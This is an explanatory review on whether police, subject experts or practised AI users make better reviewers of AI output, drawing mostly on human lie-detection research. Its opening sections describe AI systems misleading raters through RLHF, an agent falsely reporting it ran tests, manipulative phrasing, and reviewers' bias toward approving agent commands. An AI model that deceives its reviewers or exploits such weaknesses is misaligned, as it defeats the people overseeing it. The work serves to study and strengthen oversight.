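# Can particular expertise make human reviewers harder for AI systems to mislead?

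## What must a reviewer catch, and what kinds of expertise might help?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on reviewers, the people who rate, check, audit or approve what AI systems say and do. Reviewers make mistakes through haste or ignorance, but the system under review can also mislead them. One obvious remedy is to recruit people who seem hard to fool, such as detectives, intelligence analysts, subject specialists, professional writers or heavy users of chatbots. Whether such people are harder to mislead than laypeople is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied part of it for decades using human liars, but experiments in which an AI does the misleading are much newer.

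Reviewing takes several forms. In preference rating, a reviewer reads two answers from a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and marks the better one. Developers train a second model to predict such marks, then adjust the first until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater's mistakes can have lasting effects because the model is trained on them. In auditing, a reviewer looks through a system's answers, code or activity logs for harmful behaviour. In approval, a reviewer decides whether to let an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer) run a command or go ahead with a plan when it stops to ask.

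Software already does much of the first sifting, but oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Human reviewers still see things that models miss, so it matters who the reviewers are. Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 items, most of them hard for current models, from online raters and from AI systems. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%, but on 12.7% of all the items the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong.

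Unlike a senior engineer checking a junior's code, a reviewer of AI often knows less than the model whose work they are checking, and may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will even run. Such a reviewer can fall back on how the work looks or on the model's reputation. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy of answering when one knows the answer and deferring to the model when one does not. This can produce good scores while the model is mostly right, but it provides no oversight on the questions where the reviewer needed help. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence, also encourages reviewers to defer.

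A model can mislead reviewers without any wish to deceive them. If raters reward answers that look right, training favours those answers even when they are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

### How the question entered alignment research

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Most of its early researchers came from machine learning and tended to treat the human judge as a given. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) objected that a method which learns from people's answers inherits the flaws in those answers, and that only experiments on people can show how large the flaws are. When they announced the paper, they added that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to run such experiments.

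Irving and Askell's main case was debate, a review procedure in which two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone. They expected debate to improve the verdicts of judges who give up a bias when it is exposed, and to worsen the verdicts of judges who enjoy having it confirmed, because debaters would win by exploiting the bias. This suggests that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with those below it, although Irving and Askell called this an intuition and acknowledged that the threshold might vary widely between questions.

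So they asked whether anyone could pick out good judges in advance, whether skill in one field would carry over to another, and whether training would help. They drew on forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years, and suggested there might be "superjudges" too. In a footnote directly relevant to hiring, they add that knowledge of a field may be quite different from what makes a good judge of debate, and that expert political forecasters may even do worse than non-experts.

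The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, later took up the programme. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, treats systematic human error as the central problem. Random slips matter less because they tend to cancel out when many people rate the same thing, while shared errors remain. If most raters prefer the confident answer, a thousand ratings will teach a model to sound confident. The agenda traces such errors to limited attention, prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, and it assumes that the model has more expertise than the raters. It also describes the position of auditors, which is worse in some ways because they must review hours of material that is nearly all fine, often in code they have never seen before. A related UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, identifies systematic human error as a weak point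 of debate as well.

By 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, again including Irving, were making a broader claim in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They argue that human judgements enter at every stage, from the choice of training data to the supervision of finished systems, and that researchers have barely examined the quality of those judgements. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and verification that requires more expertise than the reviewer has. Limited attention, for example, affects subject experts too, and only the last bottleneck is plainly a shortage of subject knowledge.

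### Four different tasks

"Spotting a misleading AI" could mean any of four tasks, and a reviewer who is good at one may not be good at the others.

To judge whether a statement is a lie, a reviewer must judge the source as well as the statement, since a false statement may be an honest mistake. Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran all the tests and they passed. If it never ran them, the report is deceptive even if the code works. Deception is broader than lying. It means causing someone to believe something false, by a statement, an omission or a false appearance, where this serves the source's aim or where training rewarded it. The definition mentions training because, as Irving and Askell pointed out, an AI system that learned from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from what raters approve, and its answers could still mislead people.

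Manipulation is changing someone's beliefs or choices by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning or emotions, and it can be done without saying anything false. In Irving and Askell's example, a system has learned to phrase a policy argument in coded racial language because that makes it more convincing. A fact-checker could check every line and find no errors. To notice the manipulation, a reviewer has to consider how the wording affects readers, and it usually affects the reviewer too.

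Finding an error in persuasive work is a different task again, because the reviewer does not need to judge motives. A legal memo may cite a case that does not support its conclusion, and the reviewer has to find the case and read it. The reviewer needs the right answer or some way to test it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) treats even checking factual claims in AI output as already hard for people. Research can be harder still to check. AI alignment research often depends on questions such as how much weight one experiment deserves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that human experts will disagree on some of these questions even after the problem is broken into smaller parts, which leaves the reviewer with no established answer to check against.

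The remaining task is telling AI-made from human-made material. Both kinds can be accurate or fraudulent, so knowing the origin doesn't tell a reviewer whether the material is true. Origin matters to an editor or analyst who receives a document from a stranger, but a reviewer who rates a chatbot's answers already knows where they came from. The task belongs here mainly because people who are good at it can look like good reviewers in general when they may not be.

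### What each kind of expertise could offer

Lie-catching expertise is experience from a job that exposes a person to liars, such as policing, customs, judging or intelligence work. It might plausibly help with lies, and perhaps with manipulation, since an investigator will have seen plenty of pressure and flattery. But a feel for a hesitant voice or an averted gaze is no use on AI text, which has neither. Irving and Askell wanted such "tells" kept out of their debate experiments with human debaters because an honest debater might win through them, and that result would not hold for an AI. A habit of checking stories against records has a better chance of transferring. UK AISI also asks in its agenda whether AI output in expert fields carries signals like the tone or crispness from which laypeople can sometimes judge an expert's trustworthiness.

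Subject expertise is knowledge of the matter under review, such as radiology or programming. It is most naturally used to find errors, and it should also expose lies about facts in the field. It helps less against manipulation and seems to help little against disguised origin. Even within their own field, specialists may look for errors in the wrong places. They have learned what mistakes to expect from students and colleagues, but AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, as Voudouris and colleagues note.

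Familiarity with AI output is experience from frequent use or study of what AI systems produce. It is the most obvious kind of expertise for recognising AI-made material, and it might teach a reviewer where the unintuitive failures tend to be. It might also make the reviewer more trusting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of research by Anthropic, reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. That may be a sensible response to a tool that usually works, but it means that the most practised users look at fewer individual steps.

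One person can have more than one of these kinds of expertise. A programmer who works with coding agents every day has two, so if a study finds that such programmers do well, that result alone doesn't show which kind helped.

### Telling skill from suspicion

To compare a detective with a layperson, a researcher needs both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of misleading items that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest items that the same reviewer flags. The hit rate is the most natural measure of success, but it can mislead on its own because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right.

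Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates in a way that separates skill from suspicion. Imagine that every item gives the reviewer some feeling of doubt. Misleading items give rather more of it on average, but the two sets of feelings overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds some personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

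d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell the items apart. Response bias, given by where the threshold sits, is a general tendency to answer "honest" (truth bias) or "deceptive" (lie bias). *Can we trust the judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the same theory to model people who judge AI debates.

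Take two imaginary reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 0.51 | about 0.48 |
| Accuracy if half the items are misleading | 60% | 58% |
| Accuracy if 1 item in 100 is misleading | 60% | about 36% |

For A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(40%) is −0.25, a difference of 0.51 after rounding. For B the figures are 0.84 and 0.36, a difference of 0.48. B catches a third more of the misleading items, which would impress anyone who counted only catches, but B is very slightly worse at telling misleading items from sound ones. B catches more only because B is more suspicious of every item. An employer may still want that if a miss is far worse than a needless check. In principle, though, the employer could get much the same result without hiring anybody, by telling A to be more suspicious.

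The last two rows of the table show why any accuracy figure must be reported with the base rate, the share of items that are deceptive or wrong. In laboratory studies of lie detection, usually half the statements are lies, so chance is 50%, and people average about 54%. An auditor's material is not evenly split like this. If 1 item in 100 is misleading, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the misleading items.

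In practice, reviewers seem strongly inclined to trust the requests they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which the company argues for replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, describes a test on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters swapped one routine request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

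That is a hit rate without a false alarm rate, so it cannot show whether the testers failed to see the danger or had stopped looking. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject 3% of such requests, which allows a rough estimate. If the testers rejected harmless commands about that often, their d′ would be near 0.8, higher than A's or B's, even though their hit rate was less than a quarter of A's. On that assumption, the testers were fairly good at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones but had a very high threshold for rejecting them, and better-qualified testers who approved commands just as readily would not have caught much more.

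## Are police and other professionals better than laypeople at catching human lies?

Most psychologists who have tested people with expertise in catching lies have used versions of one experiment. Volunteers, usually students, tell the truth or lie on camera, for example about their attitude to the death penalty. Other people watch the recordings and judge whether each statement is true or a lie. These judges have never met the speakers and cannot question them or check what they say. In a typical study, 41 judges each watch 16 speakers for a little under a minute apiece, and half the statements are lies.

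*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of these experiments, drawn from 206 documents written between 1941 and 2005 and covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right about 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing people. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24, less than half that of the imaginary Reviewer A.

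That 54% varies little from study to study. Judges gave plain lie-or-truth verdicts in 292 of the samples, and fewer than one in seven of those samples averaged above 60%. The best reached 73% and the worst 31%, but the results furthest from the average came mostly from studies with few judgements, where chance has more effect. The largest set, with 10,304 judgements, averaged 54.3%. Journals don't seem to have inflated the average by favouring striking results, since unpublished studies scored about the same as published ones.

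One of Bond and DePaulo's secondary results is relevant to people who review AI output, because they mostly read text. Judges who watched a speaker with the sound off were right 50.5% of the time, close to chance. In experiments that compared formats directly, judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and did not differ reliably from those who had both picture and sound. A reviewer of AI text therefore loses little by not seeing a face, although all the statements in these studies came from humans.

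### Professionals and laypeople judging the same lies

About 12% of the samples consisted of people whom the researchers regarded as experts, 2,842 in total. Bond and DePaulo used the label broadly to include police officers, detectives, judges, customs officials, federal agents, polygraph examiners, psychiatrists, job interviewers, auditors and criminals.

The fairest test is to give experts and laypeople the same recordings. Nineteen studies did this, yielding 20 separate comparisons. Bond and DePaulo expressed each one as a standardised difference, d, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). The pooled result was d = −0.025, a minute difference in favour of the laypeople, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.055. The interval includes zero, so the data give no reason to think that either group is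 better. If the experts' advantage were as large as the interval plausibly allows, d = 0.055, the average expert would outscore roughly 52% of laypeople.

A looser comparison sets all expert samples against all lay samples, regardless of which recordings they watched. Experts were more accurate, at 54.5% against 53.3%, a statistically significant difference. But the two groups often judged different liars under different conditions. After Bond and DePaulo adjusted for those conditions, including whether judges could hear the speaker and whether the liars had time to prepare, the figures were 53.8% and 53.3%. On a broader measure that also counts studies with rating scales, the adjusted averages were nearly identical, at d = 0.388 for experts and 0.387 for laypeople.

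The same data suggest that experts are more suspicious than laypeople. Across all the studies, experts called 52.3% of statements true, against 55.7% for laypeople, and a gap remained after adjustment. When both groups judged the same recordings, however, the figures were 54.1% and 55.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Bond and DePaulo suggest the discrepancy may arise because student judges usually watch fellow students, while professionals judge members of another group, and people may be readier to call an outsider a liar. Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin, who reviewed six studies in 2002 and also ran their own, provide separate support for the idea that the job itself makes people suspicious. According to Palo Alto University's *Interview Style and Deception Detection*, they found no significant link between accuracy and experience or training, but experienced and trained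 interviewers were more inclined to see deceit. Professionals are therefore probably more suspicious, though this is not firmly established, and where they are, they have not been better at telling lies from truths.

A second meta-analysis from the same year, *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006), covered 108 studies and 16,537 people and reached much the same answer. (Some later accounts give 206 studies, which is the number of documents in Bond and DePaulo's collection.) Professional lie-catchers averaged 55.5% accuracy and students and other citizens 54.2%, which was not a reliable difference. None of experience, education, age, gender or confidence predicted accuracy. Both teams were summarising the same field at the same time, so many experiments probably appear in both collections, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

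Narrower reviews have similar results. Vrij's *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve* reports an average accuracy of 55% across ten studies of professionals, compared with 57% in a separate summary of studies on laypeople. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) conclude that professionals typically do no better than laypeople in studies that compare the two.

The clearest exception is in judging children's statements. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarises a later meta-analysis, which found that professionals such as social workers, police officers and teachers slightly outperformed laypeople at this task. The adults as a whole still recognised only 47.5% of the lies, no better than chance. Teachers and social workers know children well, so their small advantage may have come from familiarity with children's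 lives rather than a general skill at detecting lies.

### The search for exceptional lie-catchers

A few people could be good at catching lies even though the average is near chance. If an organisation could identify them, how well detectives do in general would not matter to it.

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan made the best-known case that some people are unusually good at catching lies. In their 1991 tests, as Vrij reports, police officers and polygraph examiners each averaged 56% and students 53%, but members of the US Secret Service reached 64%. *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, their 1999 paper with Mark Frank, reported high accuracy in two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists. The participants watched videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. O'Sullivan and Ekman also searched for individuals with outstanding scores,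 who became known as lie-detection "wizards".

Some people get outstanding scores on short tests by luck. Suppose 41 judges each assess 16 statements, and all have the ordinary 54% chance of being right on each one. It is more likely than not that at least one judge will get 13 or more right, a score above 80%. Searching through thousands of people makes the problem much worse. If 10,000 such judges each assess ten statements, about 200 will get nine or ten right. If those 200 take a second test of the same length, about 18 will get at least eight right. These 18 would have passed two demanding tests without being any better than the rest.

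In 2007, Charles Bond, who co-wrote the 2006 meta-analysis, and Ahmet Uysal made this kind of argument against the wizards, saying that chance could explain the number of high scorers. O'Sullivan replied in the same volume of the journal that they had misdescribed how she and Ekman selected people and had used the wrong statistical reasoning. As the calculation above shows, luck can explain a few high scorers if many people were screened and the later tests were short or easy to pass, but it becomes a poor explanation if the same people keep scoring highly on new material.

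Luck is also a less convincing explanation for a whole group's average, such as the Secret Service's 64%. Still, researchers have tested many professional groups, so some will score high by chance. Bond and DePaulo add that the occasional rates of about 70% come from tests with few statements, and they regard random variation as the most plausible cause. In their pooled comparison, the average difference between professionals and laypeople is about zero, so if some professions really do beat laypeople, others must do worse.

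#### Separating ability from measurement error

In 2008 Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, of 247 samples, that tested whether some people are better than others at detecting lies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) explains its logic. Judges' scores differ partly because the judges differ and partly because a short test is imprecise. Bond and DePaulo looked for three patterns that real differences in ability should produce and measurement error should not.

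A judge with real skill should be consistent, so one who does well on some speakers should also do well on the others. Psychologists measure this consistency with coefficient alpha, which is near 0 when a person's results on different items are unrelated and near 1 when they agree closely. For research purposes they usually want an alpha of about 0.70, but the alpha for judges' ability to tell lies from truths was 0.13.

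Bond and DePaulo also found that judges' ability to detect lies varied considerably less than how readily judges believe people, how believable speakers are, and how easy speakers are to read. Speakers' believability was a stable trait, with an alpha of 0.75, so some people come across as honest whether or not they are lying.

Finally, skilled judges should be good at recognising both truths and lies. The correlation between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies was −0.09, which is close to zero. This check is weaker than the others because judges also differ in how trusting they are. More trusting judges recognise more truths but fewer lies, which lowers the correlation even if some judges are more skilled than others.

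These results mean that the verdict in one of these experiments depends mostly on who is speaking and how trusting the judge is. Law and colleagues tested this again by having 126 Australian students judge German speakers whom they could not understand. They hoped that removing the words would reveal differences in how well people read voices and faces. They found no such differences, either among these students or among 117 native German speakers who took a similar test.

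O'Sullivan published a comment on the second meta-analysis, as did Pigott and Wu, and Bond and DePaulo replied to them in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008). Charles Bond also challenged the scoring in one of the Ekman group's studies and accused the group of suppressing data in another. The group replied in *Scoring and reporting* that his case rested on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript he had kept for over a decade. An outsider cannot settle that dispute from the exchange alone, which is a reason to give more weight to results from other laboratories.

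One such result is evidence that rare experts exist. Gary Bond (2008), in *Deception Detection Expertise* (a different Bond), showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. Two correctional officers scored above 80%. When he tested them again, they scored 90%, and a signal detection analysis showed that they distinguished lies from truths well, with no bias towards either answer. The retest matters because people who were merely lucky the first time should fall back towards 54%. But these are only two people, and the liars were former prisoners, whom correctional officers have unusual opportunities to get to know. It is unknown whether the two would do as well with salespeople or diplomats.

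How consistently people detect lies over time also seems to depend on the kind of lie. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students took two tests a week apart. Students who did well at judging children's yes-or-no answers about a misdeed tended to do well again. When students judged adults' true or invented accounts, scores in one session did not reliably predict scores in the other. The evidence therefore does not rule out rare talent, particularly with a familiar kind of speaker, but one high score on a short test does not prove it. The evidence also does not support using a job title in place of a test.

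### Do higher stakes bring out professional skill?

Police officers can object to this evidence because a student who lies about capital punishment for course credit has much less to lose than a murder suspect. Vrij, a leading researcher on lie detection, accepts much of this objection. He adds that suspects in police interviews are on average less intelligent than students, which may affect how well they lie, and that they lie about different things. Detectives who fail to catch students lying might therefore succeed with suspects. Aamodt and Custer raised the same concern about the studies in their meta-analysis.

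In experiments that gave only some liars a reason to succeed, judges were somewhat better at telling lies from truths when speakers were motivated (d = 0.17, from 42 comparisons in 20 studies). But when Bond and DePaulo compared whole studies, accuracy averaged 53.9% in those with motivated speakers and 53.4% in those without, which is no real difference. Judges were less likely to believe motivated speakers, accepting 53.4% of their statements compared with 57.2% of other speakers' statements. Bond and DePaulo think that a person who is afraid of being disbelieved begins to look like the popular image of a liar, whether or not that person is lying. If so, high stakes could make honest suspects look guilty as well as expose guilty ones.

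These manipulations are mild, though. Laboratory liars may win a small sum, and they hardly ever face punishment. *Detecting true lies* (Mann, Vrij and Bull, 2004) came closer to real conditions by using recordings of police interviews. Such recordings are hard to obtain, and researchers need other evidence, such as forensic results or reliable witnesses, to establish which statements were lies. They also need comparable truths and lies. In a related study by the same team, one suspect denied any part in a killing and at another point described in detail how he had helped, which supplied a lie and a truth about the same crime.

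Ninety-nine British police officers, none of them from groups that earlier research had identified as unusually good, judged 54 truths and lies from these interviews. They got 65% right. If they judged truths and lies about equally well, their d′ was roughly 0.8, about three times the laboratory average. A later study of police officers by Vrij, Mann and two colleagues used four tests built from real suspect interviews. Those officers averaged 72%, with 70% on truths and 73% on lies, according to Barrett's *Just how good are police officers at detecting liars?* (2006). Wright Whelan and Wheatcroft (2017) take such findings as consistent evidence that police can detect high-stakes lies.

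The results are good evidence that these lies were easier to detect, but they don't show whether police officers are better than other people at detecting them, because all 99 judges were officers. Law and colleagues' work suggests that accuracy depends more on the liar than on the judge, so students who watched the same tapes might well have reached 65% too. The way researchers choose clips could also make the lies easier to detect. They can use only statements that other evidence has proved true or false, and a suspect whose lie left such evidence behind may have been a clumsier liar than one who was never found out.

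Mann and colleagues also found better evidence for police expertise. Officers who rated themselves as more experienced at interviewing suspects were more accurate, as were those who said they attended to the suspect's story. Those who relied on popular signs such as fidgeting or averted eyes were less accurate. The link with experience is a correlation based on self-ratings, and Aamodt and Custer found no such link in their broader collection of studies. Perhaps experience with suspects helps only in judging suspects, which would fit the small advantage of teachers and social workers with children, and possibly the two correctional officers' success with felons.

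Besides high stakes, laboratory studies usually leave out the questioning that detectives normally do. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports that a team led by the communication researcher Timothy Levine has criticised the field for making judges sit and watch. Allowing professionals to interview people has produced very uneven results. In *Police officers' ability to detect lies within a deception paradigm*, 11 experienced officers interviewed 234 men, some of whom had cheated on a problem-solving task, and correctly classified over 90% of them as guilty or innocent. Some of the men admitted cheating, but the officers still correctly classified 87.5% of the 160 who made no admission. By contrast, in *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment*, professional interviewers questioned 243 people after a trivia game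 in which an accomplice of the experimenters had encouraged cheating. The interviewers' accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, although many of the cheats confessed. The difference between the two experiments suggests that the interview and the situation matter a great deal. Professionals did the interviewing in both, so neither shows that an amateur with the same questions would have done worse.

Detectives can also check facts. Vrij describes a murder suspect who gave a detailed account of an afternoon at a village market. The officers knew he was lying because the market had been cancelled that day. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that their meta-analysis excludes this sort of discovery. When people recall how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually learned of it days or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. A laboratory judge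 with under a minute and no evidence cannot do any of this. An auditor who can compare a coding agent's report with the logs of what it ran is more like the officers who knew about the market. We can infer little from the laboratory results about how well professionals would use such evidence. The results apply most directly to a reviewer who has only the statement.

### What the 50–50 mix conceals

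Exactly half the statements were lies in 343 of the 384 samples that Bond and DePaulo collected, and this choice affects what the 54% means. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes their data, focusing on this problem. It starts from Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people ordinarily presume others are honest, often without considering the alternative. This truth bias leads to the veracity effect, in which people are right about truths more often than about lies because "true" is their more common answer.

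The arithmetic is simple. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

In the 2006 meta-analysis, judges correctly classified an average of 61% of truths and 47% of lies, which gives an overall accuracy of 54% when half the statements are lies. With the same ability to spot lies, they would score about 60% if one statement in ten were a lie and about 48% if nine in ten were.

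This also changes the comparison between professionals and laypeople. When half the statements are true and half are lies, a group's overall accuracy and the share of statements it calls true determine its accuracy on truths and on lies. Bond and DePaulo's adjusted averages across studies imply that experts correctly judge about 56% of truths and 52% of lies, while laypeople correctly judge about 59% and 47%. The table applies those rates to other mixes of truths and lies.

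| Share of statements that are lies | Experts' accuracy | Laypeople's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 52% | about 49% |
| 50% | about 54% | about 53% |
| 10% | about 55% | about 58% |
| 1% | about 56% | about 59% |

These are rough estimates. The two averages for each group come from overlapping but different sets of studies, and the experts' extra suspicion was much smaller when both groups watched the same recordings. Judges might also become more trusting if they learned that lies were rare. But if the difference in suspicion is real, the more suspicious group does better where most people lie, as they may in some interrogation rooms, and worse where nearly everyone is honest. If one statement in a hundred were a lie, 1,000 statements would contain ten lies. Experts and laypeople would each catch about five of them, but the experts would falsely accuse about 440 honest speakers,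 compared with about 410 for the laypeople.

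## Why does experience with liars not turn into skill?

Detectives who question suspects every week have far more practice with liars than students do, yet the two groups are about equally accurate when they judge the same recordings. Psychologists have proposed two explanations for why people in general are so poor at detecting lies. One is that they rely on the wrong cues, such as shifty eyes, and miss the useful ones. The other is that liars behave so much like honest people that there are few useful cues to find.

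If people misjudge liars because they rely on the wrong cues, reviewers who have learned the right ones should do much better, and an employer could look for such people or teach the cues to others. But if valid cues barely exist, even long experience with liars can't teach them.

### What police and students believe about liars

When asked how to spot a liar, people often name the wrong cues. Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Strong, but Wrong*, asked 95 Dutch police officers and 104 students an open question about what gives a liar away. The officers were detectives or professional interrogators with an average of 22 years' experience. Among the students, 52% named averted eyes, 36% a nervous body and 28% sweating. The officers named these signs less often (23%, 11% and 12%), but another 27% of them answered only "behaviour", without saying which kind. Both groups had sounder beliefs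 about what liars say than about how they look. Officers with longer service tended to rate their own lie detection more highly, although officers on average rated themselves no higher than students did.

The belief that liars avoid eye contact is false. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003), a meta-analysis of 158 possible cues, found no link between eye contact and lying. Many of the other behaviours had no discernible link or only a weak one. The cues that were linked to lying had more to do with the story. Liars gave shorter, less detailed accounts that made less sense. They also made fewer small corrections than honest people, such as changing "two o'clock" to "no, four". Liars were somewhat tenser too, with higher-pitched voices and wider pupils.

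Even these cues were weak. The amount of detail correlated with lying at −0.20, where 0 means no relation and −1 would mean that detail always fell when people lied. DePaulo and colleagues' results therefore fit both explanations, since people name bad cues and the good ones are weak. To choose between them, researchers needed to know which cues judges respond to, which may differ from the cues they name in a questionnaire.

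### How the lens model separates the two explanations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model in the mid-twentieth century to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. A doctor, for example, estimates from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. In lie detection, the judge relies on cues, the "lens" in the model's name, to infer whether the speaker is lying.

A cue's validity is its correlation with actual lying, and its utilisation is its correlation with the judges' verdicts. If liars give fewer details and judges disbelieve people who give fewer details, the two correlations have the same sign and the cue helps the judges.

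Speakers show many cues at once, so the next step is to combine them. A researcher fits one statistical formula that predicts from all the cues who is lying, and a second that predicts from the same cues whom the judges will call a liar. This gives three quantities:

- The predictability of lying is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the truth. It is low if the cues are weak.
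- The predictability of verdicts is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the judges' actual verdicts. It is low if judges apply the cues inconsistently or respond to something the researcher did not measure.
- Matching is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is low if judges give weight to the wrong cues.

If whatever the first formula misses is unrelated to whatever the second misses, then

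accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × matching

Accuracy here means the correlation between lying and being judged a liar, not the percentage of right answers. If people fail because they use the wrong cues, the cues they use should be a poor match for the cues that predict lying. If they fail because the cues are weak, lying should be hard to predict from the cues.

### Four meta-analyses

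Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used published research to estimate the terms in this equation. They started with the verdicts, measuring across 153 samples of speakers how strongly each of 66 cues was associated with being judged a liar. Judges mostly disbelieved speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or whose stories were implausible. Eye contact, which people often mention, was one of the weaker predictors.

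They then compared these results with DePaulo and colleagues' data on actual lying. The table gives both correlations for seven cues. A positive number means more of the cue goes with lying or with being judged a liar.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Speaker seems ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Story is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
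| Voice sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Story is detailed | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Speaker averts gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Speaker makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Across the 57 cues with data on both verdicts and actual lying, the strength of a cue's link to one had a correlation of 0.59 with its link to the other, so judges tended to respond most to the cues that best predicted lying. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably interpreted in the wrong direction. Judges' usual mistake was in how much they relied on a cue. The average cue had a strength of 0.25 in predicting verdicts but only 0.09 in predicting lies. Competence seems to be a serious exception, because it influenced judges most but had almost no connection with lying, though the estimate for actual lying comes from only 90 speakers.

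The two columns came largely from different experiments, which might have differed in other ways. Hartwig and Bond's third meta-analysis therefore used only the 25 samples in which researchers had measured both correlations for the same speakers. The agreement was closer, at 0.72. Judges were also more accurate in studies where the cues they relied on better matched the valid ones, so using the right cues does help.

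The fourth meta-analysis combined the cues. The predictability of lying averaged 0.36 and the predictability of verdicts 0.63. Hartwig and Bond took the usual accuracy correlation, 0.21, from the earlier research and solved for the missing term:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Because the matching value is already 0.93, weighting every cue perfectly would raise judges' accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. A review of 249 lens-model studies of other kinds of judgement found that the thing being judged had an average predictability of 0.80. If lying were that predictable, the same judges with the same habits would reach an accuracy of about 0.47. Weak cues are therefore the larger cause of failure, as Hartwig and Bond conclude.

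The middle term, 0.63, also matters more than matching does. If inconsistency is what keeps it down, judges who applied their existing cues with perfect consistency would reach about 0.33. A 1970 experiment found a similar gain. In it, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, and a formula fitted to each clinician's own judgements nearly always beat that clinician on new cases, because it weighed the scores the same way every time.

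The 0.93 is uncertain because it was calculated from averages that come from different sets of studies, not measured directly. Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that if the two formulas' errors are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, matching would be between 0.73 and 0.86. The wrong-cue explanation would still fail, because even from 0.73, perfect matching would raise accuracy only to about 0.27. A correlation also can't prove that judges used a particular cue, since they may have responded to something that usually accompanies it.

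The cues may be even weaker than these figures suggest. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) uses simulations to argue that small studies and selective publication have inflated many of the published effects. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) explains that the existing literature could have arisen even if every cue were useless. Liars do seem to give some signal, since judges score slightly above chance across hundreds of samples, but the simulations support the view that it is faint. Brennen and Magnussen argue that courts should ignore demeanour altogether, citing a fairly realistic border-crossing study in which attention to signs such as nervousness pushed the detection of smugglers below chance.

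### Does knowing the right cues help?

Hartwig and Bond's analysis implies that learning the correct cues should help only a little. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, tested this for verbal cues, which have better support than body language. They asked 246 people whether each of 17 features, such as contradictions or descriptions of place, is more common, less common or equally common when people lie. On average, people were right about 5.5 of them. Each person then judged whether eight personal accounts of a bad experience were true. Half were invented.

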